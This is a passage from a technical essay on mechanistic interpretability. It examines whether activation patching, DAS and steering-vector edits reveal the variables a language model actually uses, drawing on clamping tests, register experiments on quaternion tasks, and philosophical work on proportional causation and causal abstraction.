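For each MLP neuron downstream of the edit, Liu and Chen record the range of values it takes in natural runs that end in the same answer, excluding the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then rerun the edited model with each of these neurons held inside its range and measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

The test works on Grant and colleagues' small network. In natural runs that end in "A", unit 3 is always 0. Clamping it to 0 after the edit to B₁ reduces the sum from 0.5 to 0, so the answer returns to "B". After the edit to B₂, unit 1 is 0.25, which is within its range, so clamping changes nothing.

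The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four models and two tasks. "Visible" pathways are the silent, hijack and distributed ones, which push individual neurons out of range. In their test, Grant and colleagues add the unnatural part of the edited state to other natural states and check whether the output changes.

| Test | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
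| Nearest-neighbor or local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection onto natural states, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because those pathways cause exactly what the test detects. For silent units, clamping is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Clamping can miss these pathways because it treats each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 in natural runs but are never both high, and a later unit responds when their sum exceeds 1.5. An edit that sets both to 1 activates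 that unit, but clamping changes neither neuron because both values are in range.

Nobody yet has a reliable test for this kind of pathway. Moving each layer's activations to the nearest natural pattern before clamping should catch such combinations, and it raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. But it failed on the gender task in Qwen (0.48) and did little better than guessing in GPT-2 (0.57).

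### Searches that find hidden pathways

How an edit was chosen strongly affects whether it works through the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, most of the effect came from the planted units in 81–100% of its successes on the gender task, because the pathway was easier for gradient descent to use than the model's own mechanism. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

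They also ran a version of DAS that could not use the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural states vary most. It still succeeded on 8–26% of examples in the gender task, and most of those successes depended on the planted pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the model stores gender redundantly.

Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers during the search helped in GPT-2, the only model where Liu and Chen tried it. The share of successes that depended mainly on visible pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while success on the gender task fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted units.

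### Results on unmodified models

Tests on planted pathways can't establish how often real models have their own, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the task with Mary and John for three of them. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than the typical logit difference between the two answers in a natural run. For full patches, differences in means and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

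The restricted search gave a different result in Qwen. With only the top one or four directions excluded, clamping flagged 49 of 154 and 47 of 155 successes on agreement, respectively, or about 30%, and 12–14% on gender. All the flagged cases came from edits at the final token, where full patches and differences in means produced none. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search with one direction excluded succeeded 2,232 times, and clamping flagged none of these successes. Those edits probably succeeded by using parts of the genuine signal outside the excluded directions.

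Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates, because clamping can itself disturb later layers and so make an edit seem more dependent on unusual activity than it is. The low rates elsewhere don't rule out wrong mechanisms, because in the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position. The results do make it unlikely that ordinary patches on these tasks often work by pushing single neurons beyond their usual values.

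### How much closeness to natural states helps

Researchers already defend their edits by showing that the edited states stay close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, after steering, patching or adding noise, states in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and norms within about 10% of theirs. But states from two different trials usually have a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 at those positions, so replacing one trial's state with another's would barely lower it. The paper also found that the effects were specific to one token position, although edits at other positions moved the states about as far. That is better evidence against general disruption, but a hidden pathway could also be specific to one position.

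Other methods are designed to keep edited states close to those the model reaches on its own. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) trains a generative model on natural activations and uses it to pull steered states back toward them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) steers along a curve fitted to natural states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average states for the seven days of the week lie in order around a loop. A straight line from one day to another cuts through the middle of the loop, where natural states are rare. Steering along that line makes the model's answer jump between days that aren't adjacent, while steering around the loop takes the answer through the days in order.

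Keeping edits close to natural states can make an edited model behave much more like an unedited one, and it removes some opportunities for hidden pathways to become active. Grant and colleagues reduced the distance of DAS edits from natural states without losing accuracy, and in a synthetic task the alignments with less divergence transferred better to new classes. They warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. The threshold for activating one may lie just outside the natural range, as it did for Liu and Chen's planted units.

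A large distance does not show that premise 3 is false either, since the difference may not affect the later layers, but it can be a useful warning. The suspicious edits in Qwen had local-PCA distances 2.5 to 7 times as large as those of full patches at the same position, unlike the wrong-mechanism successes in the planted models. Even a full patch, which copies a natural state exactly, places that state among activations from another prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the patch's measured effect can depend on those activations.

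An edited state's closeness to natural states is therefore modest evidence for premise 3, and its strength depends on how the researcher found the edit. Nobody optimizes a full patch or a difference in means to change the output, so if the distance is small and the effect survives clamping, a hidden pathway is fairly unlikely, though one that stays in range is still possible. A small distance is much weaker evidence when an optimizer selected the direction because it changes the output, since the search may have found a threshold just beyond the natural states.

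## Testing whether later computation uses the edited value

A successful edit shows that the edited quantity is *causally relevant* to a behavior, meaning that changing it changes the behavior. An explanation usually also includes a claim about the quantity's *causal role*, for example that it holds information that later layers use in a certain way. Hu and colleagues point out that one intervention result often fits several accounts of what a component does. They recommend stating the operation that the component supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities an edit should change and which it should leave unchanged.

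Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed that knowing a part is causally relevant to a behavior can reveal little about what the part does. They simulated the chip that ran early video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games they tried. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. But the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which aren't specific to any game, and a game can fail when it loses one of these functions.

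To test whether later computation uses an edited value, we need to know what results the edit should produce. Suppose a calculator's memory holds 5 and someone changes it to 7. Pressing "+ 3" should then give 10, and pressing "× 3" instead should give 21. If the edit only made the display show 10, the first result would be right and the second wrong.

### A task with a known rule

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a task of this kind, in which the model keeps track of a state that changes with each move. In one version, the eight states are the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, and each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j. The prompts use other labels. The products are i·j = k, j·k = i and k·i = j. Reversing the order of two different letters changes the sign, so j·i = −k, and the square of each letter is −1.

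Starting from 1, the moves i then j give j·i = −k, while j then i give i·j = k. The order of the moves therefore affects the sign but not the letter. The model reads the whole list of moves and then writes the state after each move, using separate tokens for the letter and the sign.

Suppose the model has just written k. Shih and colleagues subtract the average activation state for k from the average state for −k, keep only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, and add it to the activation state at the sign token in layer 12. They leave the written k unchanged. If later layers read the sign from this activation state, the model should apply the next move to −k.

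| Upcoming move | Next state from k | Next state from −k |
|---|---|---|
| i | −j | j |
| −i | j | −j |
| j | i | −i |
| −j | −i | i |

After the edit, the correct next state is positive for two of the moves and negative for the other two, so an edit that always pushed the model toward the same sign would be right only half the time.

### Whether the next move acts on the edited state

The model's next sign matched the edited state in 80% of cases, and in 91% in a second version of the task based on the symmetries of a square. With control edits in random directions, or in directions perpendicular to the subspace, the sign matched the edited state in about 2% of cases. This rate is far below 50% because a model unaffected by the edit continues from the original state, which always gives the opposite sign.

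In the *move-swap* control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and compared the actual next move with another move that would give the opposite sign. The model's answer matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points for the quaternions and 68 for the square. If the edit only pushed the model toward one fixed answer, the difference would be zero.

The *conflicting-continuation* control addresses the possibility that an activation state copied from another run already contains that run's next answer. This could happen because the prompt lists all the moves before the model starts writing states. Shih and colleagues copied natural states from runs in which the next sign was the opposite of the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases with the quaternions and 90% with the square, and gave the copied run's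 answer in the remainder.

These results also support premise 1. Editing the subspace, replacing the whole activation state with an average, and copying in a single natural state realize the same sign in three different ways. Shih and colleagues found that replacing the whole state worked no better than the subspace edit, and that a single natural state worked as well as the constructed one. The sign therefore seems to have roughly the same effect across these three realizations, though all of them come from natural states or averages of natural states.

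Shih and colleagues call the edited part of the state a *register*, because later computation reads its value and updates it. The register exists only in models that learned to write out the intermediate states. A probe could also read the sign perfectly in the original model and in one that had learned to give only final answers, since the sign is the token itself. However, the edit left both models' next-step predictions at chance. In a Mistral-7B model trained to write out the states, agreement with the edited state was 93% for the quaternions and 94% for the square. Both controls gave differences of 84 to 89 points.

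In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the point of the edit. When Qwen wrote them itself, agreement was 90% for the square but 66% for the quaternions, below the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance. The edit's influence also lasted beyond the next step: 85% of final answers for the square and 72% for the quaternions followed the edited state.

One result leaves some doubt about premise 3. With the quaternions, the edit worked mainly through a single connection, which carries the current sign through an attention layer to the position where the model predicts the next one. Cutting this connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. But Shih and colleagues report that unedited runs still gave the right next sign about 80% of the time with the connection cut, so the model can apparently get the sign by another route. The edit may have used only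 one of the model's natural ways of computing the answer.

### A steering vector on the same task

Shih and colleagues compared the register edit with a function vector, a popular kind of steering vector. Todd, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave a model examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then looked for attention heads that restored the right answer when they inserted each head's average output from correct examples. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adding it raised average accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39% to 91%.

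For the quaternions, Shih and colleagues built vectors from the five most effective heads and added them at the same layer and token as the register edit. The next state matched the target in 64.3% of held-out cases, not far below the register edit's 80%. Someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the two edits changed the same internal variable.

The edits were quite different, with a median cosine similarity of 0.254, and the steering edit was 2.19 times as long. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the steering edit's squared length lay in the register's subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering does not write directly into the register they found. They add that steering may use another register, or that later layers may convert the steering vector into a change in this one.

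Their figures also fit a simpler explanation. The steering edit is 2.19 times as long as the register edit and has a cosine of 0.254 with it, so it contains about 0.56 of a full register edit (2.19 × 0.254). Moving a little more than halfway from one sign's average state to the other's might be enough to change how later layers read the sign. More than 90% of the steering edit's squared length lies outside the register edit's direction, but that part could have no effect. One could test this by removing the part of the steering vector that lies in the subspace and measuring how often the remainder still works.

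The 64.3% success rate is ambiguous because a vector that always pushed toward the same next sign would be right for about half of the moves. A move-swap control on the steering vector would show how much of its success comes from the model applying the move to a changed state.

### Steering vectors and natural activation changes

Most language tasks have no explicit state with a known update rule. For these tasks, Shih and colleagues tested the weaker idea that steering recreates the activation state the model reaches when it performs the task naturally. If it does, copying the natural state should change the behavior, and steering should still work when the steering vector is no longer than a natural change in activations.

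The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples, either correct or shuffled so that, say, "dog" went with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". All the edits acted on the last token of a shuffled prompt. They measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

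As a reference, they replaced the last token's state with its value from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The replaced states include the one from which the model computes its next token, so the reference effect should be close to the effect of giving the model correct examples. The table shows the other effects as fractions of this reference effect.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
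|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| State copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's vector at the same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector at the same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the natural state at one layer and steering at the natural size each produced less than 2% of the reference effect. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

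The results don't require steering to have activated a hidden pathway, even though the edits were so large. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, shrinking Qwen's vector 77-fold would reduce the effect from 0.544 to 0.007, the observed value. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.032, within the margin of error of the observed 0.017. The direction may therefore have a similar effect per unit of length at both sizes. But even if the whole natural change at this layer pointed along the function vector, it would account for very little of the model's normal performance, so a readout along that direction at that layer can't explain the right answers in natural runs.

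Shih and colleagues built the vectors from attention heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but added them at layers 7 and 8, where steering had worked well in calibration. In a natural run, those heads have not yet acted at that depth, so the last token's state may contain little information about the task. This would explain both the small natural change and the failure of the copied state.

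In other experiments, natural states from a single layer were often enough. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) copied the last token's state from a prompt with examples of a task into a prompt with no examples. At the best layer, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave, compared with 10–20% without the copy. The copied state came from a prompt that asked about a different word, so it couldn't simply contain the answer. When a state for one task was copied into a prompt with examples of another, the model performed the copied task in 77–95% of cases. But a one-layer copy does not always work. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), the copy matched the accuracy of real examples on a task that required factual knowledge, but left accuracy near the 50% chance level on a categorization task.

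Effective steering does not always require such large edits either. *Genesis Steering* (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models between refusing and complying. For the median prompt, the response switched when the edit was about 0.7 to 2.5 times as large as the difference between the average refusal state and the average compliance state. An average difference can understate the size of individual differences, because those that point in different directions partly cancel. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector for the datasets on which steering worked worst. Shih and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their vectors with the changes on individual prompts.

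The comparison vectors also show that a large effect need not be specific to the task. In Llama, only the translation vector clearly favored the right answer. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked about as well as the past-tense vector, so much of the past-tense vector's effect may have had nothing to do with the past tense.

Later layers could turn an unnatural edit into a natural task state. To test for this, Shih and colleagues added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. If the layers in between had already converted the vector into something else, its effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector at or after about layer 22 of 28 in Qwen or layer 18 of 32 in Llama. By those layers, other vectors of the same length had also begun to affect the answer.

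Logit-lens readouts of intermediate states suggest that an edit's effect on later layers differs between models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that function vectors could make the right answer readable in Mistral's later layers. But in Llama and Gemma, the vectors barely changed the readouts on tasks where steering had worked even though the answer wasn't readable.

Shih and colleagues chose their two settings because steering worked well there, so the results don't indicate how often steering vectors are this large. They tested one task and one layer per model, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama might come from the tasks or layers. They copied only the last token's state, but the natural task state could lie at other tokens or be spread across several.

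### Tests for behaviors without an update rule

The register test requires a variable with known possible values, a later operation that acts on it, and a rule that gives a different result for each combination of value and operation. Most behaviors that researchers want to explain, such as refusal or a preference for certain activities, have no such rule, though some still allow part of the test.

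Games have exact rules, but a researcher must first find out how the model represents the position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on sequences of Othello moves. They edited its activations until a probe reported a different disc on one square, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the edited board. They edited every layer from a chosen one onward because they expected later layers to restore information about the original board. This makes the edit more effective but weakens the test of the edited value's role, since less later computation is left to act on it.

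Questions that combine two facts provide a looser kind of rule. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing the model's internal features for "Texas" with those for "California" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, as *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes. This fits the explanation that the model first identifies the state and then looks up its capital, but it would also fit an edit that simply made words associated with California more likely. A move-swap control could distinguish these explanations by asking for the state's largest city instead. If the model uses the edited state to look up the answer, the same edit should produce Los Angeles.

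*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) comes closer to this control. In 40 cases, a model that processes images and text received an image of a national flag and answered one of six types of question about the country's capital. Editing the model's representation of the country could change the final answer, and editing its representation of the capital as well gave better control over that answer. If the same edit to the country representation produces the appropriate answer to several types of question, the edit is less likely to be promoting a single word.

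An explanation can also predict when an edit should stop working. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal steps without writing them out. The researchers swapped activation states between prompts that shared their last input but differed in an intermediate result. At the first three positions, the model switched to the other prompt's answer in 90%, 80% and 72% of cases. By the fifth reasoning step, the figure was 0.5%. We would expect this if the model uses the intermediate result early but not later. But the swap copied the entire state, so a control for conflicting continuations would still be useful.

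Researchers can look for shared variables without first naming them. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares activation states by how the model responds to many possible follow-up requests, such as to compare, invert or update what it has just read. Two states count as equivalent if they lead to similar responses across all of these requests, so two states can count as different even if a question about the present state would not distinguish them. This extends the idea of a causal class from one behavior to many. The method then tests whether a single compact code can predict the responses or whether each operation needs its own.

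Ma and colleagues tested the method on 16 small networks whose structure they knew, and it classified 14 correctly. It wrongly found a shared code in 1 of the 12 networks without one, and this 8% rate exceeded the 5% limit they had set. With only 12 networks, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 40%.

For a behavior like Claude's preferences, a useful test may need only two questions with opposite predictions. If the "blissful" readout represents how appealing an activity is, raising it for one activity should make Claude choose that activity more often when asked which of two it would prefer, and less often when asked which it would rather avoid. If the edit made Claude name the activity more often in both cases, it would be promoting the activity's name, regardless of its effect on the readout.

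## Why a determinate effect is not yet an explanation

Premise 4 is that S is the right variable to cite, not merely one that tracks the effect. Showing that S has a determinate effect doesn't establish this, because every network has a statistic that has a determinate effect but explains nothing.

### A statistic that always passes

Let h include the activations at every token position of one layer, so that the output depends only on h. Define S as the output that the later layers compute from h. If S has the value "refusal" for two states, the model refuses from both, so premise 1 holds for any set of permitted realizations. Premise 2 holds too, because no edit can change the output without changing S. If the edit patches in a whole natural state, premise 3 also holds. Yet "the model refused because its activation state was one that leads to refusal" adds nothing to the fact that it refused.

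If we group activation states into causal classes by their effects on a behavior, the label of a state's class always has a determinate effect on that behavior. This is true in any network, even one with random weights, so the existence of such a statistic is not a discovery. To explain the behavior, we also need to describe the statistic without mentioning the behavior.

In the linear example, the behavior was y = 3h₁ − h₂, and S = h₁ + h₂ had no determinate effect on it. If we instead define S as 3h₁ − h₂, its effect is determinate. This definition is still informative, because it shows how the later layers weight the two entries and lets us calculate y without running them. With 4,096 entries and twenty more layers, we may have no simpler formula for the output than the network itself.

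A researcher can accidentally arrive at something close to the trivial statistic. Suppose they train a linear probe on the final activation state h to predict whether the model will output "yes" or "no". The final normalization doesn't change the order of the logits, so the sign of a linear readout of h determines which of the two tokens has the higher logit. A good probe could find that readout. Edits along its direction would control the answer, but the researcher would have learned only that the model outputs "yes" when "yes" has the higher logit.

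### Yablo's pigeon

Philosophers have tried to say which of several correlated variables an explanation should cite. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo prefers to say that it pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet, since the particular shade of red made no difference. He calls a cause *proportional* to its effect when it is specific enough to produce the effect and no more specific than that.

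Woodward explains the preference in terms of variables. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" does cause pecking in the weak sense, because changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pigeon from pecking. But "not scarlet" covers both maroon, which the pigeon would peck, and blue, which it wouldn't. The claim about scarlet is therefore true but leaves out which other colors the pigeon would peck. Woodward's revised principle is that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that meets the weak criterion and most fully represents how the effect depends on its causes.

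The principle allows detail. A list of every shade, marked to show which ones the pigeon pecks, represents the same dependence as "red" and explains the pecking equally well. We may use the coarser variable because the exact shade is irrelevant to the pecking once we know whether the target is red.

Red shades, and only red shades, make this pigeon peck, so "red" is itself a causal class. "A shade that makes this pigeon peck" picks out the same shades but is useless as an explanation. Someone who knows the pigeon pecks at red can predict what it will do with a new maroon or green card without first showing it the card.

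Woodward's principle can account for this difference because it requires an explanation to show the dependence, so that people can use the explanation to find answers. His example is Richard Feynman, who said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity. Feynman had helped create the theory from which superconductivity presumably follows, but nobody had yet shown what superconductivity depends on. Someone with a complete copy of a network's weights is in a similar position.

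### The scarlet-or-cyan variable

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objected to an earlier version of Woodward's principle, which required each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. A variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" meets this requirement as well as one with the values "red" and "not red", because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan.

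The revised principle deals with this objection, since the scarlet-or-cyan variable gives no information about maroon or green. The reply also applies to learned statistics, with a small change. A readout has a value for every activation state, but an experiment can still leave states out. Suppose a researcher sets a readout to −10 and to 10, and the model complies in one case and refuses in the other. If natural prompts give readouts between 2 and 4, the experiment has left out the natural range, just as the scarlet-or-cyan variable leaves out maroon and green. The researcher should vary the readout across its natural range and report the whole curve.

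### Lumping every cause together

Franklin-Hall's second objection is that fuller explanations can be worse. Suppose that food, a tickle on the chin or electrical stimulation of the brain would also make the pigeon peck. The variable "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" then covers more of the ways to produce pecking than "red target" does. By the same reasoning, we should explain a fall in the number of rabbits by citing "more foxes, a flood, hunters, influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens" instead of just "more foxes". Scientists don't give explanations like this, which give very little information about what actually happened.

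Woodward replies that the long disjunction merges several distinct variables. An experimenter can show the pigeon a red target with or without tickling it, and each route to pecking can fail separately. A blindfold, for example, stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling. Unlike the merged variable, separate variables for color, tickling and stimulation represent these facts, so the revised principle favors them.

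Networks can have the same structure. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are never negative, one later unit copies h₁, another copies h₂, and the output is the sum of the two units. The sum S = h₁ + h₂ has a determinate effect, so (h₁, h₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give an output of 2. If we disable the first unit, the outputs become 0 and 2, respectively. Disabling a unit, like the blindfold, shows that S merges two routes.

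Separate routes are harder to locate in a real network. We knew in advance that tickling a pigeon and showing it a color are different things, but an activation state has no such obvious parts. Researchers can vary any direction independently of any perpendicular one, so independent variation alone doesn't identify the distinct variables. They need to find later components that respond to one part of the statistic and not to another.

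Franklin-Hall also considers a variable that builds in the background conditions: "a red target with enough light and working eyes, or a tickle with working nerves in the chin, or ...", continued until it is true in exactly the circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. This variable is the pigeon example's equivalent of the trivial statistic. A blindfold changes its value, so Woodward's example no longer counts against it. Franklin-Hall compares an explanation that uses this variable to the one Molière mocked, that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue".

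Woodward's requirement that an explanation display the dependence is a good objection to the short version, "circumstances in which it would peck", because nobody can tell from that phrase when the pigeon would peck. The requirement is a weaker objection to the full list of circumstances. If someone could write out the list, it would let us correctly answer every question about when the pigeon pecks, and the remaining objection would be that it merges separate routes to pecking.

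Franklin-Hall suggests limiting explanations to metaphysically natural properties or, following John Campbell, preferring variables that people can manipulate. Neither suggestion helps much with networks. Nobody has a list of the natural properties of activation states. Researchers can also manipulate almost any statistic, because they can set every number in a network.

### Flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm

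Interpretability researchers have run into much the same problem with causal abstraction. DAS only rotates the activation state before making swaps, but the general theory allows a researcher to recode the state with any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on this function, one can align any network with any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that:

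- there are at most countably many possible inputs;
- different inputs always produce different states, at every layer;
- at every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

These assumptions suggest that the result holds because a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The recoding can convert such a combination into any activation state, including one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Since everything that happens after a swap can come from the recoding, the network has to be right only when there is no swap, which is why the proof assumes that it solves the task.

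In practice, swaps can have the predicted effect even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like those with Mary and John, in which the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's internal variable records the order in which the names appear. With a small neural network as the recoding function, swaps had the predicted effect in essentially every held-out case, even in language models with random weights. With linear maps, the swaps' success rate rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify trusting linear maps for this reason, though they find it tempting.

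Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, ordinary physical objects would implement any computation. The paper illustrates the problem with the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind. The proposed algorithm computes B₁, whether the objects in the first pair are equal, and B₂, whether those in the second pair are, and answers "yes" (1) if B₁ and B₂ match.

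Another circuit computes the answer D₂ directly from all four objects and outputs it. It also computes D₁, whether the first pair is equal, but never uses it. A researcher can still define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ match and 0 otherwise. These definitions give the right values for both comparisons on every input.

Suppose the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so that B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and the answer is 0. According to the algorithm, setting B₁ to 0 should change the answer to 1.

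| Edit | D₁ | D₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change D₁ alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B₁ to 0 and keep B₂ at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last edit has the predicted effect only because keeping B₂ at 0 requires the researcher to change D₂, which is the answer itself.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) describe what such a recoding loses in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* If we replace a binary variable x₁ with one that records whether x₁ and x₂ differ, every intervention still has a counterpart with the right result. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying x₂ into the new variable, so the value we write depends on the current state, and no single variable holds x₁. They prove that the only recodings guaranteed to avoid this are those that work within each variable's own group of coordinates and then, at most, rearrange the coordinates.

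Geiger, Harding and Icard are more tolerant. They are inclined to say that a circuit like this one implements the algorithm, because we can use the recoding to predict which edits will produce which results, and causal explanations are supposed to provide this kind of control. They add that we usually want an explanation to predict behavior we haven't yet observed, which requires variables that are native to the way the system works. For premise 4, it is enough that changing the first comparison by itself has no effect, as the middle row of the table shows, so that comparison can't explain the circuit's answers.

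### Two variables that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example in which two variables are equal on every input considered, but only one of them affects the output. A coarse model in which the other variable affects the output still counts as a valid abstraction, even without any complicated recoding.

For an example with activations, suppose that h₁ = h₂ in every natural run and the output is y = h₁. The table shows how three edits affect y and three candidate statistics.

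| Edit | h₁ | h₂ | Average of h₁ and h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If only natural states are permitted as realizations, then every permitted edit is a multiple of (1, 1), and all three statistics have determinate effects. The other edits show that the effect comes from h₁, but they create states that never occur naturally, and in a real network such states might activate a hidden pathway. Restricting realizations to natural states therefore makes premise 1 easier to satisfy and protects premise 3, but it also makes the right variable harder to find.

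One commenter on the puzzle proposed keeping the explanation but adding the condition that the two variables, h₁ and h₂, are equal. Explanations of typical behavior often need such conditions, since a network may have learned a shortcut that works only on typical inputs. The post's author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one. That seems right, because the output comes from h₁ even when the two variables are equal.

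### Does a limit to linear maps help?

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can create the appearance of a mechanism that doesn't exist, so allowing only simple maps, a natural response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem, doesn't prevent the problem. For example, let h₁ be −1 if the subject of a sentence is "man" and 1 if it is "woman". Let h₂ control the verb, with "are" for positive values and "is" for negative ones. Both subjects are singular, so h₂ = −1.

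The readout S = h₁ + 0.5h₂ is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman", so it identifies gender perfectly. Copying S from a "woman" run into a "man" run raises S by 2. If h₁ is held fixed, h₂ has to rise by 4, from −1 to 3, and the verb changes to "are". The network never uses gender to choose the verb, but this result makes gender seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

Sutter and colleagues produced this result in Pythia-1B, a language model that handles English agreement normally, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They call it a *parasite feature*, which links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

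The second case tests a hypothesis that a researcher might take seriously. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second problem into the first should change 91 to 81. The researchers found no such variable using rotations alone, but they found one that worked using the slightly more flexible map. Removing its two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, to 98.8%, compared with 99.1% without any edit and 99.12% on average after removing two random dimensions. Other components may have compensated for the loss. But the direction that distinguished problems with a carry was also perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, which is a second warning sign. For genuine agreement between subject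 and verb, the two directions could line up.

In the small example, testing several edits with the same readout would reveal the parasite. Raising S by 2 through h₁ instead of h₂ leaves the verb at "is", so premise 1 fails once that edit is permitted. A swap with a single learned map tests only one way of changing S.

Allowing only linear maps rules out the most extreme constructions, but it still permits trivial ones, such as the "yes" or "no" readout at the final layer. It may also exclude correct explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size, so no linear map can separate the symbols. They knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model.

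Requiring a statistic that the data determine uniquely would not help either. Joshi and colleagues point out that recovering a feature uniquely does not show that the model computes with it.

### Prediction on new inputs and behaviors

Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on prediction. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs match when one pair shows shapes and the other shows faces. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If they fail, whatever they were using represented sameness only within a limited domain. For language models, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which locating causal variables helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is given in Turkish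 lira.

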